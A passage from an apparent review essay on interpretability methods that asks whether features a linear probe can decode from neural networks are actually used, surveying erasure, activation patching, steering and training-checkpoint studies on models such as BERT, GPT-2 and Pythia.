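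They therefore trained one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the inputs. If a network had reduced its inputs to a posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. In networks trained to combine two measurements of one quantity, or to estimate the sum of two quantities, the first probe did reasonably well, but the second reconstructed the inputs about as well as it did from the copycat. The networks had rearranged their inputs without discarding the information that wasn't needed for the posterior.

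The networks may still have computed the posterior as well. They had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so they did not have to discard anything. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for a network that keeps the posterior where a linear readout can find it and everything else where that readout ignores it, like the second unit in the two-unit example. In that case, training should make the posterior easier for a linear probe to read. In the task of estimating a sum, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes did not change significantly with training. In the simpler task, the comparison was not very informative, because a linear probe could read the posterior from the copycat too.

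Smaller networks gave stronger evidence. Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with 13 hidden units to track a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements, too many to store. These networks discarded some information about earlier measurements, but less than an ideal solution would. The posterior was also considerably harder to decode from them than from a copycat that stored only recent measurements. Networks with 5 hidden units showed the same pattern. The networks still tracked the quantity accurately, so their accuracy was not evidence that they had computed a posterior.

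## How do researchers test whether a network uses what a probe reads?

To test whether later computation depends on a property that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. They can erase the property from the activations, swap in its value from another input, or push the activations towards a value they choose. All of these tests can give false positives and false negatives.

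### Erasing a direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction w. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a researcher can remove the part of h that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h·w is the probe's weighted sum without its constant, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first worked example of a probe had activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2. This gives h·w = 1.5 and ‖w‖² = 6.5, so the researcher subtracts about 0.23 times each weight from the matching activation and gets 1.65, −1.12 and 0.96. The weighted sum of the new activations is zero, as it would be for any other input treated the same way, so the probe's output no longer depends on which way an animal faces. The network then continues from h̃ instead of h.

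In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test whether a network uses a property. Removing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe may find the property along another. So they trained a linear probe, removed what it had found, and repeated the process until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They did this in the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts a word. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

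| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
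| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Erasing information about which of 12 parts of speech a word belonged to lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than removing random directions did. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much erasing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

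The drop from 94% to 7% is only weak evidence that BERT uses information about grammatical relations in particular. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, and the erasure removed 738 of them. Removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Erasing information may put a network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. Researchers can instead give the network the wrong information by replacing its activations on one input with those from another, which is usually called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations at one place in the network. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activations at that place with the stored ones. If the model now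 answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", those activations affect the answer.

The researcher can replace all the activations at that place or only the part along one direction v, which has length 1. If h_A comes from the first input and h_B from the second, the new activations are:

h̃_B = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v) v

Barez and colleagues explain that researchers can erase information to test whether performance suffers, or swap the information along the probe's direction to test whether it is enough to produce the other answer. The result depends on which layer and position the researcher chooses.

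Huang and Chang swapped activations between images in their image transformer that counts objects. The last section described patches in its final layers that contained the total count but no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, they found patches that affected the answer even though a probe could read the total count from them only poorly. They compared an image of two objects with a copy without the second object. When they moved the first object's activations from the two-object image into the copy, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The first object was in both images, so its patch must have carried something about the rest of the image.

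This second mismatch arises partly because the probe had to identify the exact count, from 1 to 10, whereas the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. In an example with three objects, moving one patch into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The middle layers therefore probably contain rough information about the count, which can shift an answer without specifying the right one. This explains the mismatch in the final layers less well, because the probe there read the exact count and the swap had no effect.

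A probe could read the count from the network's summary token, which the network uses to give its answer, with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the patches were still adding information to the token between those layers, which would have undone the swap. They tested a single network on 20 pairs of images.

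### Steering

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h, giving h + βv, where β sets the strength. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether models rely on information about what belongs to what. For the text "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for things in France and added one for things in Germany. The steering succeeded if the model then assigned a higher probability to Germany than to France. They used the same directions to decode each item's category from the activations. The table shows the results for two of their four models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

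| Subject | Llama: decoding | Llama: steering | Qwen3: decoding | Qwen3: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3, the category of an organism was about as easy to decode as the country or region of a place, but steering worked far less often for organisms. Qwen3 must still have used some relevant information about the organisms, because the researchers kept only items that the models had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test. It may have used directions other than the ones the researchers found, or the original information may have remained elsewhere and outweighed the steering.

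Successful steering is also inconclusive. A direction that makes the word "Germany" more likely would pass the test even if the model never used it to work out where Paris is. Random directions of the same size almost never worked (0.14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 56% for the chosen directions), but a chosen direction could still work just by making one word more likely.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the country of a place and then asked the model about its region and continent. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B where all three answers should have changed, the model rated the new country above the old one 30% of the time, the new region 56% and the new continent 63%. Making the word "Morocco" more likely wouldn't obviously change the answers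 about region and continent, so this result is better evidence that the direction carries information about location.

### When a used feature looks unused

Suppose two hidden units both carry the same input x, which is +1 or −1, and the network's answer is the sign of 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₂. The network uses both units. The table shows what happens when x is +1 and a researcher either sets a unit to zero or gives it the value it would have if x were −1.

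| Intervention | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1 |
| Set h₁ to zero | 0 | +1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| Set h₂ to zero | +1 | 0 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Swap h₁ | −1 | +1 | 0.2 | +1 |
| Swap h₂ | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Swap both | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1 |

Setting either unit to zero leaves the answer unchanged because the other unit still carries x. A researcher who erased one unit at a time and recorded only the answers would conclude that the network uses neither. Swapping reveals the role of the second unit but not the first. But the score changes in every case.

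Repeated erasure would find both copies, because a new probe would read x from the second after the researcher removed the first. But it only finds copies in the layer being probed. In a transformer, another copy may survive at a different position and reach the output through attention. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which do little on a task until an intervention disables another part of the network.

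Setting a unit to zero can also fail as a test if the unit was already close to zero. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 groups, according to how active they were overall and how differently they responded to one class of image. Probes could identify the class well both from units that responded much more to it than to other classes and from units that responded much less. Removing the units that responded much less did not affect how well the network recognised the class. The units that mattered most were both selective for the class and highly active.

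One possible explanation is that units which respond less to a class have activations near zero when the network processes an image of that class, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. The network might still rely on those low activations. A researcher could test this by replacing them with the same units' higher activations from an image of another class.

A probe may also read a copy that the network doesn't use. If the weights in the two-unit network were 0 and 1 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, a probe could still read x from the first unit. Erasing that unit would have no effect on the output, even though the network uses x from the second. In a large network, a probe's direction may combine parts that the network uses with parts that it doesn't.

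Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these parts in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They gave it factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learned to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384.

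The researchers ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 54 features that ranked highly in both changed 27% of answers, the largest change they found. Removing 54 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 54 random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't made its output incoherent.

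These numbers don't show that the model makes little use of what the probe reads. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers. The ranking by the probe's weights also ignored how active each feature was. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, a measure that accounts for activity, changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched its weights. On statements the researchers hadn't used for the rankings, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The study's clearest result is that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features the model uses, but the study mainly covers one layer of one model on one task.

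### When an unused feature looks used

An intervention can change the output by damaging other information. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from a removal of that size, but not whether the erasure also removed something correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore retrained BERT's final step with the correct labels for the erased property as extra input. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, so the loss of the labels was enough to account for the damage. It recovered only to 74% for grammatical relations, so that erasure had removed other useful information.

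An intervention may also favour one answer regardless of the input. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, removing shared features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The researchers take this consistency as evidence that the features control the output. But removing a general tendency to say "True" would have the same effect, whether or not the features carried information about truth. Swapping the features between true and false statements would be a better test, because if they do carry that information, the answers should change in both directions.

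A stranger problem arises when an intervention activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit carries x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third passes the input on. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher swaps in activations from a run where the input was 5.

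| What the researcher swaps | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction mixing the first and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as swapping the third unit, although swapping the first or second unit alone has no effect. The two runs differ along the mixed direction because of the first unit. The swapping formula spreads this difference over both units, which moves the second from 0 to 2, a value it never has in normal operation.

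Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that one part of layer 8 contributed little to this task. Swapping all the activations there strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8% on average, but swapping only along the most effective single direction they found there weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the component of that direction that couldn't affect later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the original single-direction swap had worked mostly by activating a dormant pathway.

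Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Inputs naturally cause variation that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected component. They applied the same check to the third unit in the small network, which does carry the input to the output. After they removed the disconnected component, the swap gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

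That number depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled. The swapping formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. But the mixed direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the check can't distinguish good from bad directions in a network with only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has many outputs.

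Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components can share a task, so a consistent change in preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The nature of the pathway is also disputed. If the small network is described as containing two copies of the input whose effects normally cancel, then the swap reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues accept this description of the small network but find it implausible that such pairs exist throughout real models.

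To decide whether a network uses a feature, it helps to compare the swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component. If swapping the whole component between two inputs has no effect, its normal variation between those inputs doesn't change the answer by itself. A large effect from the swap along one direction would then show that the researcher can control the output through that component, but not that the network normally does so.

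### Complete and selective interventions

Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Marc Canby and others for the requirement that an intervention be complete and selective. A complete intervention removes or replaces all the information about the property, and a selective one leaves other information intact.

To check that an intervention is complete, researchers can train new probes afterward. Elazar and colleagues did this with linear probes, but later layers can use information that no linear probe finds. For example, a layer might encode a property by whether two units have the same sign, which a later layer could compute but a linear probe couldn't read from the two activations. To check that the intervention is selective, researchers can test whether other properties remain decodable and unrelated outputs stay the same. The two aims can conflict. For example, erasing grammatical relations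 required removing almost all of BERT's dimensions.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measured both a probe's score and the model's output after each intervention. They wanted to separate the computation that makes a concept decodable from the computation that produces the next token. For example, a model may process a toxic remark quoted in a harassment report and continue with the harmless word "removed". For each text, the researchers traced which sparse features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B:

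| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation was clear for toxicity and weaker for truthfulness. For the four concepts tested, removing features found only in the token's trace changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the truthfulness features found only in the probe's trace hardly changed even the probe's score.

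Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and generate text through separate circuits, or groups of connected features. This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The tracing method omits features that have little measured effect on the token, so removing those features should not change it. The experiment confirms that the method identified such features, but the shared features had large effects on the probe's score and often changed the token too, so the two circuits overlap. The researchers also looked only at the next token, and information about toxicity might affect a later word in the reply.

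### What a finding of "unused" must specify

Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries in BERT depended on the inputs. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict. They repeated the experiment with that word hidden, so that BERT had to predict it from context, as in its original training. Erasing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries to some extent when it predicts hidden words.

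What an erasure experiment shows also depends on the layer. Elazar and colleagues' main experiment supports the claim that erasing linearly decodable phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer doesn't make it worse at predicting words already in its input. That doesn't mean BERT never uses phrase boundaries, since the paper suggests it may have finished using them before the last layer.

Researchers who report that a feature is unused should therefore specify the task, the inputs, the layer and position, the intervention, and the outputs they measured. They should also state whether they recorded scores or only answers.

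Even for the inputs and outputs tested, the number of trials limits the conclusion. If an intervention changes none of 300 randomly chosen answers, it could still change up to about 1% of all such answers, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Researchers can't test a language model on every possible text, so to claim that a feature is never used, they need an argument from the network's weights as well as tests of its behaviour.

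## Do features become readable before they are used?

A test on a finished network shows whether it uses a feature now, but the network may have used the feature earlier in training or might start to use it with further training. In the 1997 network of Munakata and colleagues, the trace of the hidden ball guided the looking output well before it guided the reaching output. If ordinary training follows a similar course, a probe should be able to read a feature at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but the feature should affect the output only at a later one.

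### Three measures at each checkpoint

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether features in Pythia models become readable before they are used. Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The study covers six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. Of its four families of tasks, one contained only a contrast between answer formats, and the others added distracting cues, an answer that the model already favoured, or related but wrong information.

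Xun measured three things. A probe tried to read the target property from the activations at one place in the network. Xun also examined the model's own answer score, which is the output score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. For both measures, the result is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Finally, Xun steered the model along the probe's direction and compared the change in answer score with the changes from random directions of the same length:

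z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

A z between −2 and 2 means that the probe's direction worked no better or worse than random ones.

The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much later, as the table shows for the four sizes with complete results.

| Model | Answers, step 1,000 | Answers, step 16,000 | Answers, step 143,000 | Steering z, step 1,000 | Steering z, step 143,000 |
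|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 | −1.81 | +0.97 |
| 2.8B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.97 | −2.68 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.90 | −1.88 | +0.45 |
| 12B | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.91 | −0.12 | −0.56 |

Steering was no better than random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The other five fell outside the range from −2 to 2, compared with about two expected by chance. Four of the five were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect had gone by step 16,000.

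Xun preregistered two hypotheses, and the results settled neither. The first was that the onset of control over the model would shift with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The second was that development would follow a consistent trend over training. Three of the six models showed a trend, one of them barely, and about a third of the individual series (66 of 191) went in the opposite direction. Xun explains these failures by proposing that reading, answering and steering develop on separate schedules, but this explanation was not preregistered.

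Xun also reports that features became readable before they were used in all 11 series that qualified for an analysis of order. This adds little, because a series had to reach its milestones in a particular order to qualify. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints, gave weaker results in the same direction. Under the registered rules, a test on fewer than three sizes could receive a verdict of "weak" at most.

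### Was the property readable before training?

Probes can read some properties even from networks with random weights. Xun's first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps of training, and the study reports neither a probe on an untrained network nor a control task. The near-perfect scores could therefore reflect something the models learned quickly or information already present in the prompt.

Testing probes on an untrained network shows how much of their accuracy depends on training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In OLMo-2 1B, their average accuracy rose from 59% before training to 94% by step 4,000, so most of the probes' success depended on training. But a classifier based only on which words each sentence contained reached 86%.

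Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the moral difference depended on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. The probe learned from three kinds of pair and was tested on a fourth, which shared almost no key words with them. Its accuracy rose from 55% before the network was trained to about 82% by step 9,000, while the classifier that saw only words reached 60%. The probe was detecting something the network had learned to compute, and this appeared later in training than the difference between single words.

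### Why did steering fail?

By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answer scores separated right from wrong almost perfectly. Information about the answer must have been reaching the output, but steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect. Most likely, the model used the information along another direction, or at another layer or position. Xun's steering results are evidence about the probe's direction, and don't show that the information went unused.

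Whether a probe's direction works for steering also varies from model to model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models that handle both images and text. Probes were almost perfect at every layer of both models. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but intervening along one direction or 16 had no selective effect in BAGEL.

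Xun's test was also weak in the largest models. The biggest effect in the study was a 0.016-point change in answer score, which is smaller than the change from a typical random direction in the 6.9-billion-parameter model (0.029) or the 12-billion-parameter model (0.033). This casts doubt on the single positive result as well as the many null ones.

Xun argues that the larger models increasingly ignore what the probe reads. In the 12-billion model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, while the effect of steering, as a fraction of that size, stayed at about 0.1% or less. But that fraction can shrink as the activations grow, even if the network relies on the feature just as much. A steering push of fixed size also becomes smaller relative to the activations. A push of length 1 was 26 times their typical size at step 1,000 and less than half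 of it at the end. Xun tried several strengths and found no effect at any of them in the null cases, so a push of the wrong size is a less likely explanation than a push in the wrong direction.

The study's best-supported finding is therefore that probes could decode the answer from the activations long before the models answered well. The study doesn't establish when the models began to use that information.

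### Readable before the answers are right

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found a similar gap in small transformers trained on tasks such as copying, sorting and arithmetic. Billa looked at the last checkpoint before each model's accuracy on a task passed 50%. On two-digit addition, the model with 85 million parameters got 48% of sums right, while a probe on its final layer predicted the correct next digit 84% of the time.

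Much of this gap could come from the scoring, because the model had to get the whole sum right and the probe only one digit at a time. A model that gets each digit right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would get a three-digit answer right only 59% of the time. Scoring is a weaker explanation in other cases. The smallest model copied none of its five-item sequences correctly when a probe could predict 81% of the items, an accuracy that would give 35% of sequences correct if errors were independent. Billa also warns that some high probe scores, such as those for comparing two numbers, occur even with random weights.

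Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used control tasks and started from step 1. They followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Besides probing, they asked how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes in the activations along the probe's directions. Their measure is:

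concept energy = log₂(s / r) − log₂(s′ / r′)

Here s is the share of the prediction error's sensitivity that lies along the probe's directions, and r is the share expected for the same number of random directions. The values s′ and r′ are the same quantities for a control probe trained on random labels. For example, if the real probe's directions capture 0.8% of the sensitivity, the control's capture 0.2%, and random directions would capture 0.1%, then the concept energy is 3 − 1 = 2. This means the error is four times as sensitive along the real probe's directions as along the control's.

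Concept energy first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. If sensitivity were a sign of use, this would be the reverse of Xun's order. However, the result depends on which point in the growth of concept energy is compared. Half of the total concept energy had accumulated before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. The researchers also warn against treating concept energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

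For one property, whether the next verb should be singular or plural, they compared probing with behaviour. The probe's accuracy rose fastest around step 300, while the model's own grammatical choices improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The probe's early rise may have come largely from the last word before the verb, because a classifier that saw only that word was right 85% of the time, and the probe passed that level only after about 1,000 steps. If so, the model learned to track the subject of the sentence at about the same time as its choices improved, rather than well before.

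### Abilities that ordinary instructions do not bring out

The closest parallel to the infant studies comes from image generators. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes its results in terms of competence and performance. The researchers trained small models to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. With ordinary instructions, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others failed. When the researchers strengthened the signal for blue, either in the instruction or in the activations, every run succeeded from about step 6,000.

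The same interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, so their success must have depended on something the models had learned by step 6,000, not just on a stronger signal giving away the answer. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary instructions, Park and colleagues inserted the part of the final model that processes instructions into earlier checkpoints. The combined models could draw small blue circles from about the time that the other interventions began to work. The earlier models had mainly lacked a good connection between the instruction and an ability they already had.

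This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model's own later layers produced the picture. The information was therefore usable before ordinary instructions led the model to use it. Ordinary instructions do not always start working later in training. In a version trained on photographs of faces, interventions could produce women wearing hats from roughly step 500,000, but ordinary instructions never did in 2 million steps.

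### When reading and use arise together

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found no such delay. They trained small transformers on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In 99% of the pairs both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. Detecting a wrong first answer could therefore help a model predict the second.

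The models memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training. A probe separated true from false pairs only after about 7,500 batches, and around then the models stopped predicting a correct second answer after a wrong first one. A probe on the input embeddings did no better than guessing, so the distinction did not come from the input. The researchers did not intervene at each checkpoint, but in a trained model, Llama-3-8B, steering along the direction from false to true made correct answers more likely, even after misleading sentences.

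*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports another link between decoding and use in models trained to solve a puzzle cube. Extra training on the state of the cube made that state easier to decode. When researchers wrote a different state into the activations, the models with extra training were also more likely to choose a move that suited it. The study compared models with different training, so it can't show which change came first.

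Reblitz-Richardson measured causal effects at three checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The average effect of intervening on moral information was 0.01 before training, 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at the end. Readability and causal effect both grew during the first 705,000 steps, so we can't tell from these checkpoints which grew first. Reblitz-Richardson calls the analysis exploratory, and it had no control for whether the effect was specific to moral information.

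These results suggest that the order depends on the feature. A feature that is easy to extract from the input can be readable long before the network uses it, while one that takes more computation tends to appear when it starts to improve some prediction. Park and colleagues' image generators are an exception, since they learned to combine size and colour before ordinary instructions could get them to do so.

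### What a feature's history adds

Training checkpoints can show whether a feature that seems unused in the finished network was once more important. In Wang and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model, predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could still decode those frequencies at the end of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that the most causally important features kept changing even after a model's performance had levelled off. An unused feature might therefore be left over from an earlier way of doing the task.

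*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features at seven points in the training of Pythia-160M. By the end, 64% of the active features belonged to hierarchies built around a small group that had been stable since early in training. Analyzing only the finished model would not reveal this structure.

However, the history a study finds can depend on which checkpoints it analyzes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reported that 24% of the features found in Pythia-1B's output layer faded early in training, but that share fell to 0.02% when the analysis began at step 256 instead of near the start. Xun's analysis began at step 1,000. Xun also discovered that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step numbers, and replaced it before collecting the main data.

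Even a complete training history shows only the order of events. A feature that is readable at step 1,000 may have nothing to do with the ability that appears at step 10,000. Munakata and colleagues could separate the two because they froze part of their network and kept training the rest. Billa tried freezing a layer of a small transformer for the first 1,000 steps, but the effect on later learning changed with the random starting weights. A more direct test would be to keep erasing the early feature while training continues. If this delayed the ability much more than erasing random directions did, the network had probably been building on that feature.

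## What does it mean when a model holds the right answer but gives a wrong one?

Networks carry plenty of information that their task doesn't require, but a wrong answer is more puzzling when the network carries information that would have corrected it. A language model may name the wrong manufacturer of a bus although a probe on its activations ranks the right one first. A model that handles images may call a red traffic light green although its activations for that part of the picture indicate red. Similarly, an infant may reach to the wrong place for a toy although its looking suggests that it knows where the toy is. In both networks and infants, the measurement that suggests knowledge may itself have supplied part of the answer.

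### Does the question hide the ability?

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) took the idea of task demands from developmental psychology and predicted that these demands would hurt smaller language models most, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

In one comparison, Hu and Frank gave a model number-pattern puzzles and trick problems. The model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but most people think of $3 first. In the other comparison, they either asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical or which word would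 come next, or read the probabilities it gave to the sentences or the word.

Models usually did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The effect of size was statistically significant for every task except the trick problems, though the gap stayed roughly flat in the Pythia family. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten training checkpoints on number patterns and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in training when tested in the less demanding formats.

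Guessing could explain part of this. For tasks scored by accuracy, the researchers measured the gap in log odds:

demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy in the less demanding format and p₂ is accuracy in the more demanding one. A model with no ability would get 50% by choosing at random between two answers, but perhaps 1% when it had to write one, which gives a gap of 4.6. A capable model that scored 90% and 70% would have a gap of only 1.35. The trick problems show that a model can have a large gap without having the ability, because the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but preferred other, odd answers to both.

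The grammar test avoids this problem because a guesser would get 50% in both formats. The effect of size was only just significant on that test (p = 0.046) and clearer for word prediction (p = 0.005). Hu and Frank also point out that models don't always do better at choosing an answer than at writing one. In another 2024 study they did better at writing, possibly because the wrong options were unusually plausible.

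### A probe for grammar

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) added a probe to the comparison between asking a model which of two sentences is better and measuring the probability it assigns to each. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version, on pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". On syntax, a probe on the last layer scored 97%, direct questions scored 56.1%, and sentence probabilities scored in between. He and colleagues treat the probe's score as a measure of competence and the other two as measures of performance.

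The probe had an advantage, however. It trained on many labelled sentences of the same kinds, whereas the model got a single question with no practice. To check for shortcuts, the researchers trained another probe on random numbers, with a fixed set for each sentence, and corrected the score:

corrected score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

where r is the score on the random numbers. If the probe scored 0.90 and r was 0.60, the corrected score would be 0.72. This catches a probe that succeeds without any information about the sentences. But random numbers carry no information about which words a sentence contains, so the control can't show whether the real probe relied on particular words. A probe on an untrained network would be a better test of that.

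The chat models, which have had extra training in following instructions, provide more persuasive evidence. This training hardly changed the probe's scores, but it significantly improved the models' answers about grammar. The base models' wrong answers therefore probably came more from a lack of practice with the question than from a lack of grammar. For questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap absorbs shocks, the extra training made little difference.

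### Facts that a model doesn't produce

Grammar is a general skill, so a probe can learn it from examples. It can't learn from other examples who made a particular bus. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore looked for hidden knowledge of individual facts. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and defined knowledge as:

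K = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (total number of pairs)

The result depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

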